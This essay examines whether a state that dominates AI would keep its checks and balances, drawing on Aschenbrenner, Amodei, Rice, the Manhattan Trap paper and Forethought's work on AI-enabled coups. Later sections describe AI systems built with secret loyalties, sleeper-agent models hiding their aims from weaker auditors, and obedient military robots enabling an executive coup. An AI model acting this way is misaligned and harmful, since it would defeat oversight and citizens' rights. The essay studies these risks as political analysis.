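# Domestic Politics, Succession and Drift Inside a State That Dominates AI

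## What AI dominance is and who inside the state would hold it

AI dominance is a lead in artificial intelligence so large that no other state or likely coalition of states can resist the leader militarily or economically. No state has reached that position, but some researchers and company leaders think one could within a few years. Most of what they write about it concerns which state gets there first and what happens to the others. A dominant state would also have domestic politics. It is uncertain whether its elections would still change policy, whether courts and legislatures could stop a leader, faction or company from taking control of the AI systems, and whether a state that began as a democracy would still be one thirty years later. The United States is the obvious case to consider because its companies lead, and China is the obvious example of an autocracy that might get there instead.

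### Dominance and the older term

Much of the literature uses the term "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom was writing about a single AI project, but later writers have often applied the term to a country. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the neutral term "actor" for whoever gains enough superiority to achieve "unilateral military and economic dominance over the rest of the world". Whether that actor is a country, a government or a small group of people matters a great deal to the citizens of the winning state, though it makes little difference to the countries being dominated.

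EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, adds that the advantage is relative to its time, since technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that dominating others may be much harder than destroying them. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other, but neither dominated. AI dominance is a slightly weaker condition than Bostrom's, because it requires that others be unable to resist the leader but not that the leader rule them.

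The main reason to expect a lead of that size is that AI can do AI research. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, whoever has the better systems also improves them faster, so the gap grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans, so the growth rate of combined human and AI effort should jump once the AI share rivals the human one. Amadori and colleagues quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

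This kind of feedback loop does not necessarily produce a runaway lead, though, because rivals with capable systems can run the same loop, and those without them can sometimes copy the leader.

### Where things stand in December 2026

American companies lead by months. According to Epoch AI, an AI research group, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a US government test with its own set of benchmarks, put that Chinese model about eight months behind in April 2026. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The best Chinese models are open-weight.

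The same gap can look tiny in test scores. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The two measures are consistent, because gaining a few points near the top of a benchmark can take half a year.

For dominance, though, averages matter less than the skills a military would want. In July, Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2% on cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. By October Moonshot had a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 64% on a different cyber index, up from 41% for Kimi K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). American models were improving over the same months, so the jump doesn't prove that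 the gap closed, but it suggests that a large deficit in one skill need not last long.

Observers disagree about whether China is closing the AI gap with the US. In September, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described Chinese companies catching up with less computing power by being more efficient, and noted that US agencies had accused six of them of training on American models. Two months later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described them slipping up to nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on such copying.

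Neither forecast amounts to dominance, because a China seven or nine months behind in software could still resist with its nuclear weapons, armed forces and factories. The American lead also depends partly on Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. So dominance remains a hypothesis about what happens if AI research accelerates a good deal and the leader's rivals can't keep up.

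### Power over other states and power within one

TheSentence "the United States would control the world" contains two claims, one about the country's power over the rest of the world and one about who inside the country would hold that power. Stead and Hobbs separate the two, listing a military advantage that neutralises adversaries' defences under one kind of harm, and coups, democratic backsliding and the corporate capture of governing bodies under another.

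A country could dominate other states without its rulers becoming entrenched at home, and rulers could become entrenched without their country dominating others. A dominant state might still vote its governments out every few years, while a small autocracy might use AI surveillance to make its ruler impossible to remove without becoming a threat to other countries. The main dispute about the domestic politics of a dominant state is whether dominance abroad tends to produce entrenched power at home. Amadori and colleagues raise this issue against those who want democracies to win the AI race. They find it unclear whether the winner could keep its internal stability, "especially in the case of democracies".

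### Who could hold the systems in the United States

A frontier AI project is a company or government programme that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. In the United States the leading projects are private companies, so their executives control the systems. Property and contract law let them decide what to train, whom to serve and on what terms. They also keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run it. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it cannot easily supervise what happens during a training run. Stead and Hobbs note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, which gives those three firms some power even over models they did not build.

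The president has a good deal of authority over all this without owning any of it. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and presidents appoint the heads of the departments and intelligence agencies with the Senate's consent and can usually dismiss them. Export control law lets the executive branch decide which technologies may leave the country, and the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to keep renewing, has let presidents require companies to put defence orders first. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War showed that how far such powers apply to an AI company is unsettled.

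The armed forces and intelligence agencies buy access to AI models by contract and can run them on classified networks, where the developer may see little of what the users do. They could build their own systems if Congress paid for it. Formally, they must obey the president's orders, but only lawful ones, and officers swear their oath to the Constitution. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 keeps federal troops out of ordinary law enforcement, though the Insurrection Act gives presidents a wide exception.

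On paper, Congress is the strongest of them all. It could license frontier AI projects, forbid them, or buy them out. It controls federal spending, can compel testimony, and can impeach and remove a president. But a divided Congress may use none of these powers. A statute needs both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto, and conviction after impeachment needs two-thirds of the Senate.

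The courts can rule that any of the others has acted unlawfully and order it to stop. The precedent closest to AI is from 1952, when President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War and the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that he had no authority to do so. Truman complied, and the mills went back to their owners. But courts have to wait for somebody to bring a case, they tend to defer to the executive on national security, and they have no troops to enforce their rulings.

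These bodies, together with the states, the press, the voters and the career officials inside the agencies, make up the country's checks and balances, which are the powers to block or remove those who govern. Nearly all of these checks depend on people who will carry out lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. If AI systems do those people's work, the checks could become weaker or stronger, depending on how the systems are built. An AI system has a *singular loyalty* if its builders openly make it obey one person or small group above the law or the institution. It has a *secret loyalty* if it appears to serve the institution while covertly serving someone else. *Law-following AI*, by contrast, is trained to refuse unlawful orders, even from its owner or the government.

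Lines of authority are simpler in China. Xi Jinping, the general secretary of the Communist Party, also chairs the commission that commands the armed forces, which answer to the Party. Courts work under Party leadership, and the legislature ratifies the leadership's decisions. In 2018 it removed the two-term limit on the presidency. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies, but they need regulators' approval to offer a chatbot to the public, and a 2017 law obliges them to assist the intelligence services. A Chinese AI lead would therefore start out much closer to one person's control, and who would inherit the systems is a more open question than who could seize them.

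### Words for political change

Six terms cover most of the ways in which power inside a dominant state might move, or stop moving.

- *Democratic backsliding* is the step-by-step weakening of checks and fair elections by people who won office lawfully. After winning Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's party used its two-thirds majority in parliament to write a new constitution and new election rules.
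- An *executive coup* happens when a sitting head of government unlawfully removes the remaining limits on their own power. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru did this in April 1992 by dissolving Congress and suspending the constitution, with the army's support.
- *Capture* means that one leader, faction or company gains control of AI systems that were meant to answer to the whole state. An engineer could bring it about by hiding a backdoor in a system on which the government relies, a possibility that Amadori and colleagues mention.
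- *Turnover* is the replacement of one governing party or leader by another through an election. American voters produced one in 2024, when the presidency passed from the Democrats to the Republicans.
- *Succession* is the passing of power from one ruler to the next, by any procedure or by none. When Stalin died in 1953 the Soviet Union had no agreed way to choose a successor, and Nikita Khrushchev came out on top after several years of manoeuvring.
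- *Drift* is gradual change in what a state's institutions or leaders pursue, without a formal break. American presidents fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without a declaration of war from Congress, and nobody amended the Constitution to allow it.

The categories overlap. Every turnover is also a succession, and slow backsliding can look a lot like drift, although backsliding is deliberate.

### Five views of what would happen

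People who have thought about a dominant state's future hold roughly five views. Some expect courts, legislatures and elections to contain AI dominance as they have contained other large powers. Others expect rapid capture, because whoever controls a system strong enough to overpower foreign armies could also use it to overpower domestic opposition quickly. A third group expects slow erosion, in which elections are still held and fairly counted but decide less and less. A fourth expects reversal through elections, with each new government undoing much of what the last one did with its advantage, so that the state never pursues one course for long. A fifth expects lock-in, in which neither insiders nor outsiders can change the regime or its goals any more, because AI has removed the succession crises and the drift that ended earlier regimes.

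## The view that constitutional government would hold

Most people who expect a dominant democracy to stay democratic have said so in passing. Leopold Aschenbrenner was mainly predicting how fast AI would improve and explaining why Washington would take charge of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was describing what could go right with AI. Condoleezza Rice, the former Secretary of State who now directs Stanford's Hoover Institution, was arguing for light regulation. Their remarks mix four independent arguments: that American power is already divided, that open societies notice and fix their mistakes, that wealth and safety calm politics, and that the realistic alternative is an autocracy in the same position.

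### Divided power

In *The Project*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take over the direction of the leading AI companies by 2027 or 2028, and he defends this partly on constitutional grounds. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, would be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that a chief executive with sole command of it could stage a coup. He considers the companies' own safeguards weak, writing that special governance structures at AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". (In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within five days.) He would rather rely on courts, laws and the readiness of generals to refuse illegal orders, which have a record of centuries. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century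 politician who trusted long-established institutions over ones designed from scratch. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes him saying that the country's checks and balances "have held for over 200 years", despite some drastic changes in technology.

The best evidence that constitutional government would hold is its record with nuclear weapons. American presidents have had them since 1945, and as Aschenbrenner points out, the armed forces could already kill nearly every civilian in the country or seize power, but they haven't done either. Nobody proposes letting private companies hold nuclear arsenals as a check on the government.

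But a president can't use nuclear weapons to arrest senators or clear a street. Ruling by force would take thousands of soldiers and police officers, and many of them might refuse. In *The free world must prevail*, Aschenbrenner explains what would happen if a foreign dictator no longer needed them. The dictator could control a robotic army and police force "programmed to be perfectly obedient", and would no longer have to fear coups or popular rebellions. The same would be true of an American president with the same machines. Aschenbrenner notes that a company's chief executive wouldn't need the staff's cooperation to stage a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them, but he doesn't extend the point to the White House. He writes that anyone would find it hard to resist the temptation to use such power, and that he hopes "dearly" to rely on the wisdom of the Framers of the Constitution.

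This argument relies on human officials more than the other three do. The Constitution would still divide legal authority after machines took over the work of soldiers and clerks, but a court order matters only if whoever holds the weapons obeys it. Law-following AI could in principle obey court orders more reliably than people do. Whether it actually would obey them depends on who trains it and who can retrain it, and the Constitution's long record does not help predict that.

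Aschenbrenner concedes that almost nobody has worked out how the checks would operate inside a government project. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, since Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national effort would require, says more bluntly that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this".

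He also hopes that allies would help restrain the leader. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against others without each other's consent. The precedent isn't encouraging, because Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear research in 1946 and Britain gave up its veto in January 1948. An ally that controlled something the leader couldn't replace, such as the best chip factories, would have more leverage, at least until the leader built its own.

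Some advocates of American dominance show little concern for divided power. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, sent a *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* on how to secure American "dominance for the next century". It proposes several programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, all accountable to the president, and an AI computing cluster on a military base, which a general would lead under the president's AI czar. The plan gives Congress and the courts no part in supervising these projects and, if anything, would put more AI systems under the presidency. The memo ends with the hope that advanced AI will reflect and strengthen the nation's values, which suggests that SCSP took the country's constitutional stability for granted.

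### Mistakes in the open

Rice's argument relies less on the people in charge. On the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025, and again in a Stanford Engineering interview, *The future of emerging technologies*, she argued that democracies are safer stewards of new technology. There will be mistakes whoever leads, she says, and she would "rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy", where Congress holds hearings and reporters investigate. She says the Chinese government would hide them and lie about them, as it did with COVID. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Condoleezza Rice*, describes how she used public criticism herself that July, speaking up about the Trump administration's crackdown on university research funding, which she thought was endangering the American lead.

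In a talk summarised by the Hoover Institution, Rice said that authoritarian governments gain strategic advantages from having fewer constraints, but that Americans shouldn't respond by imitating China.

Aschenbrenner gives a more philosophical version of this argument. He supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants institutions that allow error correction, experimentation and competition. This would be a reason to prefer a democratic winner even if China's leaders meant well, since well-meaning leaders who can't be corrected will eventually be wrong about something important.

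American history gives the argument some support. From 1956 the FBI ran a secret programme, COINTELPRO, to disrupt political groups it considered subversive. Burglars who broke into an FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971 found documents about it and sent them to newspapers. A Senate committee investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, and in 1978 Congress passed a law restricting domestic surveillance for foreign intelligence. This correction took more than twenty years from the start of the programme.

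A dominant state might not have twenty years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from later in 2026, Amodei describes American political institutions as very slow. Congress can need several years to act, he writes, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for a vast number of AI systems that each outperform human experts.

Correction also depends on people, including some who are not officials. Reporters and campaigners could use AI to examine far more evidence than they can now, but they would still need an insider to leak or testify, and somebody with the authority to act on what they found. A government project that moved a few hundred researchers into a secure facility, as Aschenbrenner expects, would have few potential witnesses, and even fewer once AI did most of the work.

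Rice favors light regulation beforehand partly because mistakes can be corrected afterwards. That makes sense for a faulty product or a bad procurement decision, since Congress and the press can still respond. But after a mistake such as giving one office sole command of an automated army, the people who would normally correct it might no longer be able to.

### Wealth and safety

Amodei's optimism in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) rests on foreign policy and has little to do with courts or generals. He proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to become militarily superior, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. If this worked, the result might be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet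 Union dissolved that year, and many people agreed with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama that liberal democracy had no serious rival left.

He expects prosperity to help constitutional government hold within each country. Better mental health, well-being and education are all associated with lower support for authoritarian leaders, and authoritarianism grows out of fear and resentment. Military safety could also help, because a government that faces no serious foreign threat has fewer emergencies to justify special powers.

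This argument hardly depends on officials, because voters could be rich and safe in a country where AI did most of the government's work. It does depend on a correlation, though, and Amodei himself calls the link from technological and economic progress to democracy "a very loose trend". Rich democracies have seldom broken down, but their governments also needed their citizens to work and pay taxes. Amodei raised this concern in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that if AI removes that need, ordinary people could be comfortable and have no leverage.

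He also argues in his 2024 essay that uncensored AI could give every dissident an adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, and that dictators would be unable to block it. That might work against a government whose AI is worse than the coalition's. It would help citizens of the country with the best AI much less, because their government is the one most able to block or monitor what outsiders send them.

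His more relevant suggestion for domestic politics is that AI could watch for violations of fundamental rights by courts and police, making constitutions "more self-enforcing". This would replace some of the human vigilance that the argument from divided power depends on. He admits that his ideas for improving democratic government are vague and may be "unrealistically utopian", and he doesn't explain in the essay who would control the monitoring system.

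### How Amodei's position moved

In 2024 Amodei already saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and wrote that its triumph was "perhaps not even likely". By *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had become more worried about the democracies themselves. He ranks the actors that might use AI to seize power or entrench themselves: the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies that are competitive in AI second, non-democratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies fourth.

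Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence agencies on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could get round those safeguards. Amodei ranks democracies so high for this reason, which also weakens the argument from divided power. He adds that some democracies are already letting the safeguards erode. He still wants to arm democracies with AI, comparing them to an immune system, which is necessary but might attack the body it protects.

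He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He doesn't think existing law is enough to stop the surveillance, because the government could probably record conversations in public places on a huge scale without violating the constitution, and AI could use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties. He would support new civil liberties legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment. His main fear about autonomous weapons is "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to help oversee them.

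He lists AI companies as a danger, which he calls "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to do. They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, but they have the computers, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people whom they could manipulate. Ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders, is unlikely to be enough to restrain them.

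In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he goes further, writing that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI as capable as he expects. He proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and giving judges or a legal review panel an "off switch" for them. He also proposes that people facing government action in court or from a regulator have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. He still wants a coalition of democracies to lead, but its members would now have to adopt safeguards like these. Some of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, since export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, but others would bind it. He had hoped that democratic leadership would favour democracy, and now treats democracy as needing new law to survive.

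### A fragile democracy or an autocracy

Someone could doubt everything above about courts, reporters and prosperity and still want the United States to win. A dominant China would start with no independent courts, free press or competitive elections, and AI could then remove what has limited dictators until now. Aschenbrenner describes AI systems using near-perfect lie detection to check every citizen for dissent, and notes that such a dictatorship might be permanent, as no past one has been. Amodei makes a similar point that repression now needs people to carry it out, and some of them have limits to their cruelty. A would-be American autocrat would first have to defeat institutions that the Chinese leadership never had to face, which would take time and give others a chance to stop the attempt.

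This is a good argument about which winner to prefer, and it doesn't depend on American officials being especially virtuous. It is much less useful for judging how likely democracy is to survive. If a dominant United States had a 40% chance of still being a democracy after thirty years, and a dominant China had a 5% chance of having become one (both numbers are invented), the United States would be much the better winner, but American democracy would still be more likely than not to end. The American advantage would also shrink if capture came quickly. Once one person controlled the systems in Washington, the comparison would be between two autocrats, and there is no general reason to think the American one would be better.

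The comparison also leaves out futures in which nobody dominates. Aschenbrenner calls an international treaty "fanciful" because either side could break out of it too easily. Amodei warns that a balance of power between several AI states could still leave each autocracy free to repress its own people. Both might be right, but the case against a Chinese victory doesn't prove their claims about arms control and rivalry. Some critics add that racing to win would make American democracy less likely to survive.

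Amadori and colleagues observe that people who want a democratic coalition to lead generally don't predict with confidence that it will. They favor pursuing a lead because it improves the odds. By that reasoning, the odds that the winner stays democratic deserve attention too. The invented numbers can be extended by assuming that one of the two countries will dominate and that the United States has a 70% chance of being the one. Raising that chance by ten points would then add 3.5 points to the probability that the dominant state is a democracy thirty years later. Raising American democracy's chance of survival by ten points would add seven.

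## The view that power over other states becomes power at home

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if an AI system could defeat any foreign military, whoever controlled it could also defeat their opponents at home. The paper is responding to writers like Aschenbrenner, who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. It accepts their main assumption, that superintelligence would be this powerful, and concludes that American democracy would be least likely to survive in the circumstances that make the race look worth winning.

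### From foreign armies to domestic opponents

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage over states without it.
2. Only a few people control the system. They might be a company's executives, the leader of a project or one part of the national security establishment.
3. A system that can overpower foreign armies can also overpower people at home who don't have one.
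4. So the few people in control have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, and a successful coup becomes far more likely.

Democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of those few people.

Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if military capability leapt ahead very quickly and the system could stop other countries from credibly threatening nuclear retaliation. They don't try to prove that anyone would gain such an advantage. If progress were gradual, other states would have time to build their own systems, steal the leader's or attack the project before it succeeded. Anyone who expects gradual progress can therefore reject the argument's premise, but they also lose the main reason for racing. It would be inconsistent to claim that superintelligence would make China unstoppable abroad but add little to a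 president's power in Washington.

The claim that few people would control the system is less secure. A country can be far ahead of other countries while its own projects stay close together. If export controls left China two years behind while three American companies stayed within two months of each other, the United States might dominate the world, but none of the companies could easily dominate the other two. Two months could be a long time in a rapid intelligence explosion, though. Rival projects would also protect the country less against a president than against a chief executive, because a president might have contracts with all of them.

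Whether power over foreign armies becomes power over domestic opponents also depends on what the AI can do. A system that could only find every Chinese submarine would greatly strengthen American dominance but wouldn't help anyone take over Congress. Superintelligence would be more general, and could also design small drones, plan a political campaign and do the work of officials. With a system like that, power abroad does seem to become power at home, as long as the people in control no longer need much help from anyone else.

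One possible solution is to build AI that puts constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, for the same reason that people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman doubt there would be time for this in a race, because the winners would have developed their system quickly, in secret and without asking the public. They would prefer that the United States and China both hold back. They think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer restraint if it trusted the other to hold back too.

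This last part doesn't fit well with the rest. They reach it by treating each state as a single actor that wants to survive and would count the disruption of its political system as a loss. Yet their warning about coups assumes that a country's leaders and its citizens can want different things. A president who expected to control the system might not see the end of checks and balances as a loss.

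### Survival at the controller's discretion

Amadori and colleagues call sudden seizures of power with AI "snap coups". The speed matters because most checks on power are slow. Congress can't impeach a president in an afternoon, and the Supreme Court can't hear a case that quickly.

The writer Michael Dickens (2026) states the conclusion more strongly in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*. He thinks that if people still have civil liberties after artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrives, it will be only because those who control it allow them to. He expects ASI to end liberal democracy "by strong default", even if it reliably does what its operators want and even if a democracy builds it first.

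In his example, the head of a superintelligence programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, decides to seize power. The president can send troops to capture the data centres, but the AI can defeat them. Congress can order the programme to hand over the system, but the programme can ignore the order. The example starts when the AI can already beat the army, so it barely covers the months before, when the president could still dismiss the programme's head or cut off the electricity. Whether anyone would act during those months depends on whether people outside the programme knew how far it had got.

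Power today is much more spread out than in this example. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns even 1%. Dickens considers whether gradual progress could preserve this kind of balance. In this scenario, everyone would get a personal AI assistant well short of superintelligence. Developers would then build a slightly better one, too weak to defeat all the existing assistants together, and give it to everyone before building the next. A developer who kept the new model to itself would risk a fight with the rest of the world, which it would lose.

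He gives this perhaps a 1% to 10% chance of avoiding the problem of developers who refuse to share. Progress would have to be slow everywhere, and he thinks enforcing that across borders would be no easier than enforcing the pause in AI development he would prefer. So gradual progress is a good reason to doubt that anyone will dominate soon, but a country already in a race can't simply choose it.

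### Loyal machines and exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes in much more detail how someone might take over. Forethought is a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. The three researchers consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They estimate that a leading project could run one to ten billion copies by 2030 if each copy ran as efficiently as a human brain, and that each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person.

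They think such AI would add three risks to the ordinary risk of a coup. One is singular loyalty, in which AI openly puts one leader first. An AI's builders can decide whom it obeys, whereas a general has to earn soldiers' loyalty and can lose it. The researchers don't expect singular loyalty to arise automatically, since armies and governments would face pressure to make their systems follow the law. But leaders would have good reasons to want obedient systems even if they had no plan to seize power, and they already have the authority to push for them.

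An AI system's loyalty can also cause problems in less dramatic ways. In one of Forethought's illustrations, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some of the engineers also want ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would hurt productivity. The system will therefore carry out legal instructions even if they could help someone seize power later.

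Another risk is that an AI system could be secretly loyal to a particular person or group. Foreign governments or officials might build such a loyalty into a system, but the greatest danger comes from the leaders of AI projects. A chief executive who had already replaced the staff with obedient AI could direct it to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, without any human employee knowing. That generation would help to build its successors, and eventually the armed forces might buy one. Researchers have already demonstrated "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. Auditors would look for secret loyalties, but they might be using much weaker AI than the company they were inspecting.

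The remaining risk, exclusive access, arises when only a handful of people can use the most capable systems, and it doesn't require any government to deploy AI. They might restrict access for respectable reasons, such as security. They could then develop weapons without employing anyone who might alert the press, take control of machines that the armed forces already use, or get far better political advice than their opponents. Rival projects matter most here, because access isn't exclusive if a competitor has something similar. The researchers agree that a single leading project would make a coup significantly more likely, but they still see a serious risk with several.

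### An executive coup in stages

A president attempting an executive coup would rely mostly on singular loyalty. Forethought illustrates this separately for the civil service and the armed forces, and the two examples fit together fairly well.

A popular president announces that AI will take over a large share of the executive branch's work. The systems must put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign and the press objects, but the president goes ahead. The resignations help the president, since those who leave are probably the ones most likely to have refused an unlawful order later. Opponents sue, but the judges, under pressure from the president, let the automation proceed.

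Meanwhile, tensions rise with a foreign rival, and the armed forces buy robots that can replace soldiers. The president insists that the robots obey the commander in chief. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, but in the rush nobody settles what the robots should do when the two conflict. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says current law might well allow a military robot that simply follows the president's orders.

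At this point nobody has staged a coup, and a lawyer could defend most of what has happened. But the president now has AI systems that can watch opponents, produce propaganda and search the constitution for weak points. Suppose the Supreme Court then rules against an attempt to postpone an election, and the president sends robots to close the Court. Some of them obey. Human commanders elsewhere have to decide quickly whether to intervene, without knowing how many robots would fight them. If they wait, the president has probably won, and can later replace even loyal supporters with AI.

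Congress could have prevented this by refusing the money, the judges by ruling the other way, and the officials who bought the robots by insisting that the law came first. The scenario happens only if all of them give way, so it is less likely than any single step in it. It also suggests that the important decisions come early, when they look like disputes about procurement and efficiency. Once the robots are in service, anyone still trying to stop this has to be willing to fight them.

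### Whom a ruler needs

All of this assumes that rulers have always needed other people to obey them and that AI could end that need. The best-known formal account of the need is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, or who could become one of the leader's essential backers. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In an American presidential election, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is roughly the smallest set of voters who can produce an Electoral College majority. In a military dictatorship, the winning coalition might be a few dozen generals and officials.

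A leader has to stop members of the coalition from going over to a challenger. Private rewards, such as money and jobs, go only to the coalition, while public goods, such as roads and fair courts, benefit everyone. Which of them is cheaper depends on how many people the leader has to please. With $1 billion to spend, a dictator with a coalition of 1,000 can give each member $1 million. A president with a coalition of 50 million could give each of them only $20, and would do better to spend the money on roads. (The figures are invented.)

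Coalition members also consider how they would fare under a different leader. If the coalition has W members, the selectorate has S, and a challenger would choose new backers more or less at random, each current member has about a W/S chance of keeping their place. For 1,000 members in a selectorate of a million, that chance is one in a thousand, so they stay loyal. A dictator can therefore benefit from having a huge number of people who could replace the current backers.

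Obedient machines would shrink the coalition, because they don't need to be paid and can't defect to a challenger. The leader might eventually need only the people who could retrain, repair or switch off the machines. The theory suggests that such a leader would have almost no reason to provide public goods, but also that those few people would be hard to keep loyal. If only ten engineers could do the job, the selectorate (S) would be tiny too, a challenger would need most of the same ten, and each of them could demand a great deal. The leader would be secure against the coalition only once AI could maintain the machines without them.

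Political scientists dispute how well the theory fits the evidence. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the book's statistical results disappeared when they controlled properly for democracy. The theory also mostly leaves out duty and habit, which are major reasons soldiers follow orders. It is more useful for identifying whom a ruler depends on than for predicting what the ruler will do.

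### Why coups need coordination

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist, looked at the same dependence from the plotters' side in *Seizing Power* (2014). As Davidson summarises Singh's thesis on AXRP, soldiers don't want to fight their fellow soldiers, and nearly all want to end up on the winning side, so each one's decision depends on what the others seem likely to do. Plotters therefore try to make the coup look finished. They seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or they call the top officers to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed, and watch whether anybody objects.

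A minority can win because soldiers can't safely ask each other which government they prefer. If a tenth of the army occupies the important buildings and nobody speaks up, the other nine-tenths may accept the new government even though most of them preferred the old one.

In Spain, by contrast, a coup attempt failed in February 1981. Civil Guards stormed parliament and held its members hostage, and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. In the early hours King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and said he had ordered the armed forces to defend the constitutional order. Officers who had been waiting to see who would win now expected the coup to fail, and it collapsed within a day.

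South Korea is a closer parallel to the executive coup described above, because its president gave the orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, and a military decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Soldiers and police went to the Assembly, but 190 of its 300 members got inside, some by climbing fences. At about one in the morning they voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later.

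Some commanders had obeyed only part of their orders. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's special forces, testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak said he considered the order unlawful and didn't carry it out. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, of the command that defends the capital, testified that he received a similar order and told troops on their way not to cross a bridge over the Han River. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers. The Constitutional Court didn't believe him, and removed him from office in April 2025. It said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

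The commanders obeyed some of their orders, and special forces flew to the Assembly, broke windows and went in. But the commanders also hesitated and stalled for a couple of hours, which gave the lawmakers enough time without anyone in the army having to lead a revolt.

### How much automation would be enough

Robots that followed the president's orders would not have stalled, and Yoon would have needed only a few hundred of them at one building to change the outcome in Seoul. That number is tiny compared with the South Korean army. Forethought notes more generally that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

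Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through twenty people, each with an independent 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all twenty obey is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If machines that always obey replace fifteen of them, the chance rises to about 59%. Real officers don't decide independently, because, as Singh found, they watch each other. That could help a plot, since one officer's obedience encourages the next, or ruin it after the first open refusal.

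Davidson argued on AXRP that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only a tenth of military AI systems if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Their inaction would let the coup succeed, even though designers might have chosen it as the safe response to conflicting orders. The loyal systems would also act without having to be convinced that the coup was succeeding, so the plotter wouldn't have a coordination problem, but the human defenders still would.

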